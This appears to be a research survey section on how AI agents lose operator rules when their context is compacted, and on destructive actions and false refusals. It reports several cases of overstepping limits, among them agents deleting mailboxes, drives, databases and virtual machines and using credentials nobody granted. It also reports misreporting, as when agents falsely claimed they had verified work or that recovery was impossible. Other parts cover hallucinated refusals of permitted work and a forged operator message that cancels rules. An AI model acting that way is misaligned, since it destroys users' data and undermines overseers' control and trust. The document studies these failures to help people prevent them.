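GLM broke rules in about half its runs when it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, so its good record in the main test came from its own summaries. Chen concludes that the summarising model causes the failures, not the acting model. That is slightly too strong, because Claude broke rules about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Still, an operator who switches to a cheaper summarising model may make the agent more likely to break its rules, even if the acting model stays the same.

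As Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction raised violations further, to 78% after four rounds. A method that kept the oldest and newest messages produced no violations, but this was because every rule in the benchmark came at the start. The method would not give the same protection to a rule that the operator adds halfway through a job.

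The rule's place in the context mattered too. Chen gave the same rules to three models through different channels. After compaction, violations did not rise for rules in the system message, which the harness preserved, but they rose by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in a memory entry and 33 for rules in a tool's output.

The problem also appeared in software that developers use to build agents. With DeepSeek-V4 as the agent, violations rose from 0% to 65% in LangGraph with a summarising step, and reached 95% with the summariser from the LangMem library. AutoGen's buffer, which keeps only recent messages, dropped the rule every time, and the agent broke it in all 20 runs.

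### Organisational rules and trained norms

Compaction raised violations of some kinds of rule much more than others, which is not visible in averages over all nine of Chen's tasks. In the five tasks with organisational rules, such as writing only in English, keeping purchases under $100 or deploying only to one region, violations rose by 50 points. In the other four, which used norms that models learn in training, violations rose by only 6 points. None of the models disclosed a customer's social security number or switched off audit logging more often after compaction than before.

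Models refuse requests for data such as social security numbers whether or not the operator forbids them, so losing a rule against them makes little difference. An organisational rule forbids something that would otherwise be helpful, such as emailing a lawyer, and the model can't know from its training that this company objects. A safety test that only requests social security numbers may therefore find nothing wrong with an agent that lost every company-specific rule when its context was compacted.

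The maintenance agent's ban falls between trained norms and organisational rules. When one of Chen's tasks asked the model to drop data on a production database, violations rose by 14 points, more than for the other trained norms but less than for any organisational rule.

### What long runs and real sessions lose

Chen's sessions were short, used tight summaries and always ended with a forbidden request. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same loss in long runs by stronger models. On ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. To prevent cheating, the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. These rules appear only in the first user message, so after compaction the model sees them only if the summary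 includes them. The summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule has no way back in. Part of the rise may also come from the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted more often than Claude and so supplied more of the later summaries. The models differed widely:

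| Model | Average rules omitted (of 3) | Summaries omitting all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged which rules each summary kept. A researcher labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels and mostly agreed with them. When they disagreed, the model had usually marked a rule as kept that the researcher marked as lost, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

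Task scores did not reveal the loss of rules. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the harness compacted their contexts early and often or late and rarely. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out by rereading its own files. Its code shows what it was building but rarely what the operator told it not to do.

Real sessions show the same bias. Salle and colleagues used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between users and agents. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A second judge, from another company, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of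 19% and found the same gap between categories.

The 81% survival rate is much higher than the 17% in *Lost in Compaction* (2026), which Salle and colleagues cite. *Lost in Compaction* tested mostly open-weight models with smaller context windows, and simulated compaction by cutting runs off at 100,000 tokens.

Salle and colleagues then asked whether agents broke the rules that their summaries had lost. On ProgramBench, they took runs with no violation before the first compaction and checked whether the agent broke each rule before the next compaction. Agents broke 23 of 3,940 lost rules (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 kept rules (0.3%). In the SWE-chat sessions, agents broke 7 of 24 lost rules that came up again (29%) and 26 of 137 that were kept (19%). Agents broke lost rules more often in both datasets, but either difference could easily be chance. Salle and colleagues do not claim that the losses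 caused violations.

Some agents cheated for other reasons. Of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs that broke a ProgramBench rule, 10 did so before any compaction. The GPT models mostly broke rules after a summary had dropped them, but their summaries dropped most rules nearly every time, so the order of events does not show that losing a rule caused a model to break it.

These low rates are consistent with Chen's 30%, because Chen ended every session by asking for something the missing rule would have forbidden. In ordinary work, an agent may never have occasion to do what a lost rule forbade, in which case the loss does no harm. Half of the constraints lost from the SWE-chat sessions never came up again.

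### Missing rules and available unsafe actions

The factorial experiment by Ying and colleagues varied these conditions separately. They gave five models six kinds of office and technical task, each with a safe way to finish, and changed three things:

- whether the task was urgent;
- whether the operator's prohibitions stayed in the context or disappeared partway through the run;
- whether the environment offered a tool that could carry out an unauthorised action.

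The harness removed the prohibitions by replacing the history with a summary that kept the goal and the progress so far. The researchers left the prohibitions out deliberately, so the experiment measures the effects of losing them, not how often agents lose them. The unsafe tool appeared only after the agent had completed the proper preliminary steps. The three factors make eight combinations, and each model attempted each task five times under every combination, for 1,200 runs in all.

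Combining urgent and ordinary tasks gives 300 runs in each row:

| Prohibitions | Unsafe tool | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| In context | Absent | 0% |
| In context | Available | 9.3% |
| Missing | Absent | 0% |
| Missing | Available | 55.0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because an agent cannot carry out an action that none of its tools allows. When agents had a tool that allowed the action, losing the prohibitions made unauthorised actions about six times as common, raising the rate from 9.3% to 55.0%. But in 28 of the 193 runs with an unauthorised action, agents broke rules they could still see.

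Urgency had a smaller effect, raising the rate of overstepping from 49.3% to 60.7% when the prohibitions were missing and the tool was available. The increase was largest in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 36.7% to 63.3%, while MiniMax-M2.7 became slightly less likely to overstep.

Ying and colleagues then tried ten new tasks, all urgent, with the prohibitions missing and the tool available. Agents took an unauthorised action in 62% of the 250 runs. Across models, the rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7. Across tasks, it ranged from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for rolling back a production deployment. The task closest to the maintenance agent's job was a cleanup of old records in which the missing rule banned permanent deletion, and its rate was 28%.

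When the researchers repeated the ten tasks with the same tools and urgency but kept the prohibitions in view throughout, none of the 250 runs included an unauthorised action. With that many runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. It can also be higher on other tasks, as in the first experiment, where it was 9.3%.

That comparison changed two things at once, because agents that kept their prohibitions also kept their full history. A final test on four of the tasks separated the two factors. Agents with the full history took no unauthorised actions, and neither did agents with a summary that included the prohibitions. Agents whose summary omitted the prohibitions took unauthorised actions in 87% of runs. That figure is high partly because the researchers chose tasks that had already produced many violations.

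The summaries also stated the goal more broadly than the operator had. In the rollback task, the operator had asked only for a plan, but the summary said the goal was to recover the production service and mentioned that a direct rollback was available. This wording could have prompted the agent to act even if no rule had been missing. But when the researchers kept the wording and added the prohibitions, the agent asked the release owner for permission.

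The risk in a particular job depends on how often compaction drops the rule, how often the agent then has a chance to break it, and how often the agent does so. Salle and colleagues measured the first, and their SWE-chat sessions give a rough idea of the second, since half of the lost constraints came up again. Ying and colleagues measured the third. However good its summaries are, an agent with broad delete permissions has far more chances to break a lost rule than one that can only read files.

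### Putting the rules back

Chen proposes a fix called Constraint Pinning. The harness copies the operator's rules into a store that compaction does not touch, inserts them word for word into the new context after each compaction, and checks at every step that they are still there. In Chen's main test, this reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, a negligible share of the histories that trigger compaction in practice.

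Repeating a ban could make an agent refuse permitted work, so Chen also tested seven allowed actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. Three models completed these 99% of the time with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it stayed in its original place in the full history. Pinning also remained effective when the harness inserted the relevant rule among 15 others.

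Pinning the rules failed most clearly when a later message claimed to come from the operator and cancelled them. Agents broke the rule in 17% of 60 runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override from the conversation lowered this to 10%, a difference of only four runs. The model cannot tell from the text alone whether the operator sent the message, so Chen concludes that operators need a separate, trusted channel for changing rules.

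Pinning also needs a rule that the harness can recognise and quote. An operator's passing remark that customers are still using the old server this week amounts to a ban on deleting it, but a harness looking for rules could easily miss it. In Chen's tests, putting the rules in the system message worked as well as pinning. It is also simpler for operators who control that message.

Both methods only return the rule to the context, where the model may still neglect it. Chen tested pinning in sessions far shorter than the maintenance agent's several hundred steps. Pinning would not have helped the agents in the factorial experiment that broke rules that were still in their context. Blocking the action outside the context does not depend on the model following the rule.

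### The OpenClaw mailbox deletion

In February 2026, an agent deleted email from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She was running the agent, OpenClaw, on a Mac mini. OpenClaw is open source, and users connect it to their own accounts. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

Willison reproduces Yue's screenshots of what followed. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and then wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes. TMTPost's *Deleting Database and Emails* (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were deleted.

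Yue wrote that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that she had given the instruction only in the chat. A rule in MEMORY.md, a file where OpenClaw keeps lasting notes, would in effect have survived.

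This explanation fits Chen's results, but it is still Yue's diagnosis, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. TMTPost states it more firmly, citing a review after the incident without naming a reviewer. Yue was less certain. In replies quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that standing instructions to be proactive had caused the deletions. She answered that she had removed all such instructions she could find, might have missed something, and had not yet worked that part out. The summary the agent was working from would help settle the question.

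Compaction of the original instruction also cannot explain why the agent did not obey Yue's orders to stop, because those were the newest messages in the conversation. They may not have reached the model while its commands were running, or the model may have read them and continued. According to Tom's Hardware, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but the messages in her screenshots all contained other words.

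Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act without her approval. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it replied that it did remember and had violated the rule, and that it had now saved the rule in MEMORY.md. This reply is weak evidence about why the agent broke the rule, because her question restated it. The agent could have claimed to remember the rule even if the rule had been missing from its context while it deleted her email.

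### Why an agent cannot notice the loss

Suppose the operator banned all changes to production in one version of the maintenance job and never mentioned production in another. Compaction could turn both histories into the same summary S. The model would then choose an action a with the same probability, p(a | S), in both versions, so it would be equally likely to stop and ask about a missing rule whether or not there had been one. More careful reasoning about S would not help, because S is identical in both versions.

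Asking whether the action seems acceptable doesn't help either. In Chen's sessions without the rule, models took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time, since most of the requests were ordinary and useful. An agent that has lost a rule can therefore truthfully report that it is following every instruction it still has.

An operator can spot a lost requirement more easily than a lost prohibition, because something expected, such as an incident number, stops appearing. The operator sees no sign of a lost prohibition until the agent does what the rule forbade.

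Sometimes the summary contains a trace of the missing rule. It might mention that the agent is waiting for approval, or that it turned down an earlier request to change production, and a careful model could infer that a rule exists. Without a trace, the agent can only take precautions that don't depend on noticing that a rule is missing, such as asking for confirmation before every irreversible action. In one task by Ying and colleagues, the operator had asked for a recommendation on abusive accounts and forbidden the agent to suspend them. Given the same summary, which omitted the ban, DeepSeek-V4-Flash suspended five accounts, while hy4-preview first asked the policy lead for approval.

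An agent could also reread its original instructions after every compaction, if the harness keeps a copy. Salle and colleagues tested a version of OpenCode that saved the full history to a file and gave the file's location in the summary. Task scores did not improve, and the researchers did not report whether agents used the file to recover their rules. An agent that has no sign of a missing rule has no particular reason to open the file, so the harness would have to tell it to do so after each compaction.

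## Actions on hallucinated targets and hallucinated refusals

A lost rule or misread log does no damage until the agent executes a command. Whether that command is unauthorised often depends on the agent's assumptions about what the command will act on, whether the operator allows it, and what an earlier step achieved. If one of these assumptions is false, the agent can reason correctly from it and still destroy the wrong data.

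The maintenance agent could delete a production table because it believes the table is on staging. It could know the table is on production but treat the instruction to clear old data as permission to delete it. Or, if the operator has told it to archive every table first, it could delete one without noticing that the archive copy failed. Querying the server's name would catch the first error, asking the operator would catch the second, and opening the archive would catch the third.

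A hallucinated target is a file, account, server or other object that the agent invented or guessed without checking. An invented target does not exist, while a guessed one exists but may be the wrong one. An agent can also misparse a target by garbling a name or path that was correct in the request. A wrong guess can do more harm than an invented target because the command acts on a real object, whereas a command to delete a missing file normally just returns an error.

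None of the published accounts of the accidents below mentions rerunning the destructive step with a clean context, so degraded reasoning can at most be inferred. Many also come from the person who lost the data and draw on the agent's explanation, which the agent may have invented.

### Wrong targets

In November 2025, a developer asked the agent in Google Antigravity, a programming tool, to clear a project's cache. According to AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive While Clearing Project Cache*, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. The `rmdir` command removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. Because `d:\` is the top of the drive, the command wiped the whole drive instead of one folder. The developer said attempts to recover the files largely failed, and Google said it was investigating. TechRadar's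 *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* adds that the tool was in Turbo mode, which lets it run commands without asking first.

The drive existed and the developer had asked for something much narrower, so the most likely explanation is a misparsed path that lost everything after the drive letter. The model may have written the short path itself, or software between the model and the terminal may have truncated a longer one. In the second case, the model's reasoning could have been sound.

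The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 looks more like a guess. PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the sequence:

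1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that its credentials did not match.
2. Instead of stopping to ask, it decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data.
3. To do so, it searched the code and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway a single delete request, which removed the production database and all the backups on the volume.

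The deletion took nine seconds and disrupted the business for about 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware (2026), and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed the recovery.

The volume was real. The agent was trying to fix a staging problem, so it most likely guessed that deleting the volume would affect only staging, and it did not check. Nothing in these accounts suggests a long run or a damaged context, so the case for degraded reasoning is weak. The deletion would have been unauthorised even if the guess had been correct, because the agent had gone looking for a token that nobody gave it for this purpose. In a passage reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Crane says the agent chose the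 deletion "entirely on its own initiative".

In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a wrong-target error that led to a handful of reports of GPT-5.6 deleting users' files. On many systems, the variable `$HOME` holds the location of the user's home folder, where most personal files are. The agent tried to point `$HOME` at a temporary folder, then mistakenly deleted the real home folder. If the change to `$HOME` has not taken effect where the delete command runs, a command meant to delete the temporary folder deletes the user's files instead.

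Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake" and said it mostly happened when users gave the agent full access without a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) or automatic review. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI considered it extremely rare, but promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer permission settings. The statement Willison quotes doesn't establish whether the agent's reasoning had degraded.

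An agent can also choose the right folder but be wrong about what it contains. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who asked Claude Code to repair a set of programs using copies and leave the live files alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. The account rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

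Sometimes a user's error leads to the agent's mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that when the developer Alexey Grigorev moved to a new laptop, a small setup error caused the automation to misidentify the real system. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates but erased production. An agent that reasoned perfectly from that setup could have done the same. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support team, and blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and execute the changes.

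### Assumed permission

An agent can identify a target correctly and still be wrong about what it is allowed to do to that target. The best-documented examples come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. The card includes summaries that an automated monitor wrote after reading agents' work inside the company.

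In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the summary. Sol looked for them in one namespace (a named group of resources) and did not find them. It then chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking, killed their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

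The substitute machines were real, so Sol guessed the targets rather than inventing them. It made a separate error about permission, treating the user's approval to delete three particular machines as approval to delete any three. Sol should have asked the user when the lookup failed, since the user might have mistyped the names, someone else might already have removed the machines, or they might have been in a different namespace.

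In another case, a job on a remote machine could not read its files in cloud storage. Sol searched hidden credential stores on the local machine, copied an access-token file and two cache files to the remote one, and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to find credentials or move them between machines. Sol had the right targets but treated the goal as permission for whatever the goal required, much as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found.

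In these cases, agents acted as though silence were consent. None of the cases shows an agent inventing an approval, such as by claiming that the user had said yes when the user had said nothing. Compaction could plausibly produce that error. If the operator approves a list of tables for review and the summary records only that the list was approved, the agent might read this as permission to delete the tables. An investigator can check for an invented approval by searching the operator's original messages, but identifying assumed permission requires judging what the operator meant.

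Models are fairly good at following an explicit rule to ask for confirmation. OpenAI tested whether its models, while operating a computer, asked for confirmation when a written policy required it. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions, where 1 is perfect. The cases involving the virtual machines and the credentials were harder because the user had written no rule covering them.

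### A failed step mistaken for a success

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. He asked it to rename its working folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reconstructs the accident from Gupta's analysis.

The agent recognised that it could not rename a folder it was inside, and sensibly proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder, but the command failed. The agent carried on as though the folder existed and started moving files into it.

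When the destination of a Windows `move` command does not exist, Windows treats the destination as a new name for the file. If an agent moves `a.txt` to a missing folder called `project`, Windows renames the file to `project`. Moving `b.txt` there renames that file to `project` too, overwriting the contents of `a.txt`. Each further move destroys the previous file, until only the last one is left. Every command can appear to succeed, and the agent discovers the problem only if it looks inside the folder.

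Gupta pointed out that the agent never performed a read-after-write check, reading back the result of a change before relying on it. Listing the directory after `mkdir`, before moving any files, would have shown that the folder was missing. When Gupta could not find the folder, he asked the agent to undo its work, but it tried to recover the files from the folder that had never existed.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to an invented target, although the agent had a reason to expect the folder to exist. Its original error was misreading a result. Gupta had described the job as a simple file-management test and the agent's plan was sensible, so an ordinary error seems more likely than degradation from a long context. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes the events as reported and alleged. It links to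 what Gupta presents as the full session record, which would let an investigator repeat the step.

A false result can also spread from one agent to the next. In another case summarised in the system card, Sol changed a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although its reasoning showed that it knew it had not. When challenged, it found that its script assigned the expected answer instead of computing it. Another agent that read the draft would have believed the false claim.

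### Overeagerness is not degradation

OpenAI found that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The company took unfinished coding sessions from its own staff's work, had each model continue from the same points, and used another model to simulate tool responses. A monitor graded each model's actions from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring.

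Sol took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and staff monitoring during internal use found an increase of similar size. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. No action by Sol reached level 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan. The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge shown one real and one simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

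OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase, and it noticed stronger effects when the system prompt instructed the model to keep going. The highest reasoning settings give the model more room to reason, so degraded reasoning is a poor explanation for the increase, even though the results were worse for the user.

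The comparison supports this because both models continued from identical points, so a difference between them cannot come from one having received a worse context. It could still come from Sol coping less well with the same flawed context. The comparison also doesn't show how many of Sol's level 3 actions would disappear in a clean context, because OpenAI did not report a version with the history cleaned up. OpenAI advises users to supervise the agent especially on long runs, where overeagerness and degradation are hardest to separate.

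A second test in the system card measured accidental destruction more directly. The researchers placed a user's changes and data in the workspace, where a careless agent would overwrite them during its task.

| Model | Left the user's data intact | Left it intact and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

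Sol therefore failed to protect the data in about 17% of these deliberately difficult cases, and Luna in 27%. OpenAI had given earlier models prompts urging extra caution in this evaluation, but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them so that it could work more independently. That change may partly explain the small gap between GPT-5.5 and Sol. In another 39% of cases, Sol left the data alone but failed the task.

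Press reports have tended to treat the two problems as one. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reported users' complaints of deleted files alongside the system card's warning about overreach. The investor Matt Shumer, for example, said the agent had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. But in the `$HOME` cases that Sottiaux described, the agent deleted files by mistake because its command pointed at the wrong folder. Telling it to respect the user's wishes more closely would not fix that error.

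### Hallucinated refusals

An agent can also stop because of an obstacle that does not exist. A hallucinated refusal is a refusal, or a claim of inability, that rests on a nonexistent rule, limit or block. The term is not standard. Researchers more often write about over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A hallucinated refusal need not have anything to do with harm. It can take three forms:

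- **False inability:** the maintenance agent claims that it cannot restore a deleted table, although the server keeps backups and the agent has the command to restore them.
- **False rule:** it claims that the operator forbids deletions on weekdays, but the operator never mentioned weekdays.
- **False block:** it reports that the staging server denied access, although it never tried to connect or the connection succeeded.

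An operator can check the reason an agent gives for refusing. If the agent claims it can't perform an operation, the operator can try the operation or read the tool's documentation. If it claims a rule forbids the operation, the operator can look for the rule in the original instructions. If it claims the operation was blocked, the operator can look for the block in the harness's log. The time of the log entry matters because a real block that has since cleared is not a hallucination. If the agent says only that it isn't sure which server it has reached, it has made no false claim, and stopping may be right.

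*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025), the closest related work, calls a similar behaviour "learned incapacity". It treats refusal as something that changes over the course of a conversation rather than following a fixed rule. Its descriptive model uses quantities such as "pressure" and "competence" to interpret conversation logs, without claiming that they correspond to anything inside the language model or its training. It therefore cannot show why a particular false refusal happened. Degraded reasoning is one possible cause, as when Claude Sonnet 4 told Hong and colleagues that a long chat history lacked dates it in fact contained.

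### Replit: both errors in one accident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on changes. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, a file called replit.md also contained instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent still ran `npm run db:push`, a command that applies changes to the database, and the production data was lost. The model was apparently Claude 4 Sonnet.

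The agent later said it had panicked because the database appeared empty. If it believed that, it may have thought there was no data left to lose, which would be a false belief about the target. It may equally have come up with this explanation only afterwards. The agent broke a written rule, but these accounts don't establish whether the rule was still in its context at the time or had been lost, as the owner of the OpenClaw mailbox believes happened with her agent.

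When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that rollback did not cover databases. Both claims were false. In a post of 19 July, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as reversing database changes.

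The agent's false claim that recovery was impossible could have made the data loss permanent. Lemkin might have stopped looking for the data, or overwritten the remaining copies by rebuilding the database. Such a claim therefore needs checking more urgently than most other claims of inability, and someone should check it before anyone changes the system again. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claim.

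### How the two errors differ

| | Acting on a wrong target | Hallucinated refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Depends on backups outside the agent's reach | Usually easy to reverse by asking again, using another agent or doing the work by hand |
| Visibility | The action may go unnoticed, but the damage is plain once someone looks | The refusal is plain at once, but may look like a genuine limit |
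| Who bears the cost | Often people who never used the agent, such as PocketOS's customers | Mostly the user who asked |
| How to measure it | Compare what changed with what the operator authorised | Set tasks that are possible and permitted, then count stops and check the reasons given |

Public incidents misrepresent how often each error occurs. A deleted production database attracts millions of views, while a developer who hears that a tool can't do something will probably find another way and report nothing. Even when an agent deletes files, the user may not find out from the agent. The Claude Code agent that followed the junctions told its user to stop and read because it had broken something, but Gupta learned of the Gemini CLI failure only when he could not find his folder.

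Tests can correct the imbalance if they include permitted work, as Chen's tests of pinned rules did. If an operator measured only destructive actions, an agent that never did anything would appear safest. OpenAI has an evaluation that measures how often an agent asks for confirmation when the task is ready to carry out and no policy or ambiguity calls for a question. An unnecessary question is milder than a false refusal because it tells the user nothing untrue, but it also leaves the job undone.

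### When acting is worth the risk

The difference in costs can be turned into a rule for when to act. Let q be the chance that the target is wrong. Acting on the right target brings a benefit B, acting on the wrong one causes a loss L, and refusing costs R. All three are in the same unit, such as hours of work. The expected values are:

value of acting = (1 - q)B - qL

value of refusing = -R

The agent should act only if the first is greater than the second:

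(1 - q)B - qL > -R

Moving the terms with q to one side gives B + R > q(B + L), so the condition is

q < (B + R) / (B + L)

Suppose that deleting an old staging table saves the operator an hour, refusing loses a quarter of an hour while someone does the job or answers a question, and deleting a production table by mistake loses 200 hours. The maintenance agent must then not delete anything unless the probability that it has the wrong target is below 1.25 / 201, or about 0.6%.

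The threshold depends heavily on whether the loss is recoverable. If a tested backup reduces L from 200 hours to 2, the threshold rises to 1.25 / 3, or about 42%, and quick guesses become reasonable. Railway's delayed deletion has this effect. An agent can count on such protection only if it knows that the protection exists and covers the target. In the PocketOS case, the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted.

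Overconfidence is especially damaging at such a low threshold. Suppose the agent estimates a 0.5% chance of a wrong target and therefore acts. The expected results, in hours, depend on the true chance:

| True chance of a wrong target | Acting | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | -0.005 | -0.25 |
| 2% | -3.02 | -0.25 |
| 5% | -9.05 | -0.25 |
| 20% | -39.20 | -0.25 |

If the estimate is right, acting is slightly better than refusing. If the true chance is 5%, following the same rule loses almost nine hours more on average than refusing each time. An agent that underestimates q by a fixed amount d should act only when its estimate is below the threshold minus d. With a threshold of 0.6%, underestimating q by one percentage point makes that limit negative, so even complete certainty would not justify acting. In software tests by Kaddour and colleagues, agents overestimated their success by tens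 of percentage points. Those estimates were for whole tasks, and identifying a target is often easier, but the rule leaves almost no room for error.

Operators would also struggle to confirm that an agent is accurate enough. If the agent identifies the target correctly in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.6%, the operator would need roughly 480 correct identifications in a row on jobs that resemble the real one, so a few weeks of trouble-free cleanups would not be enough.

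The agent has a better choice than acting or refusing on the basis of its own estimate, which is to check the target first. If a check costs c hours and reliably reveals a wrong target, the agent can then refuse at cost R and avoid the loss L. Checking is better than acting straight away when

c < q(L - R)

With q at 0.5%, the right side is about one hour, so a check that takes less than an hour is worthwhile even though the agent's estimate is already below the threshold for acting. A one-minute query is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong target exceeds about 1 in 12,000. In most of the accidents above, the agent could have run a quick check, such as listing the new folder in Gupta's project or looking up what the Railway volume held. But the check must query the system itself rather than rely on the agent's notes.

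### When stopping does harm

The rule favours caution because refusing does little harm in the example, which is not always the case. Suppose an agent is moving a live service to a new server, has switched off the old one, and then stops because of a rule that does not exist. If the outage wastes 50 hours of work and the other values stay the same, the threshold becomes 51 / 201, or about 25%. If stopping does as much harm as the worst mistake, the agent should continue whatever the value of q. The harm from refusing can also change during a job, since stopping before the old server is switched off might waste only a few minutes. An agent should therefore settle its doubts before the first step that it cannot leave half finished.

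Refusals become unreliable in long contexts. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast, all since replaced by newer models. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that an agent can carry out with simulated tools, along with harmless counterparts. To make the tasks as easy as possible, they gave the agents detailed instructions and the name of the first tool to call. They then padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of other text before or after the task, such as random tokens, fiction, encyclopaedia articles or other task descriptions that the agent had to ignore.

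Adding random tokens after the task moved some models' refusal rates in opposite directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without added text and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its main text. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1's was steadier until the model approached its maximum context, where refusals rose sharply.

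GPT-4.1-nano was right to refuse harmful tasks, so its extra refusals were not in themselves hallucinated. But the added text contained no new rule and no new information about harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered the refusals, so they question whether the refusal rate measures safety at all. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%. When the researchers extended the text to 800,000 tokens, the model's ability fell further, but it refused less often than at 200,000. A rising refusal rate is therefore not a dependable warning that the model's ability is falling.

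The researchers accessed the models through different services, which may have caused some of these changes by applying their own safety filters. Random tokens are also a poor substitute for the logs and code that fill a real agent's context. In addition, a language model classified which replies were refusals. GPT-4.1-nano classified its own replies, though the researchers found that its labels closely matched GPT-4o's on a sample.

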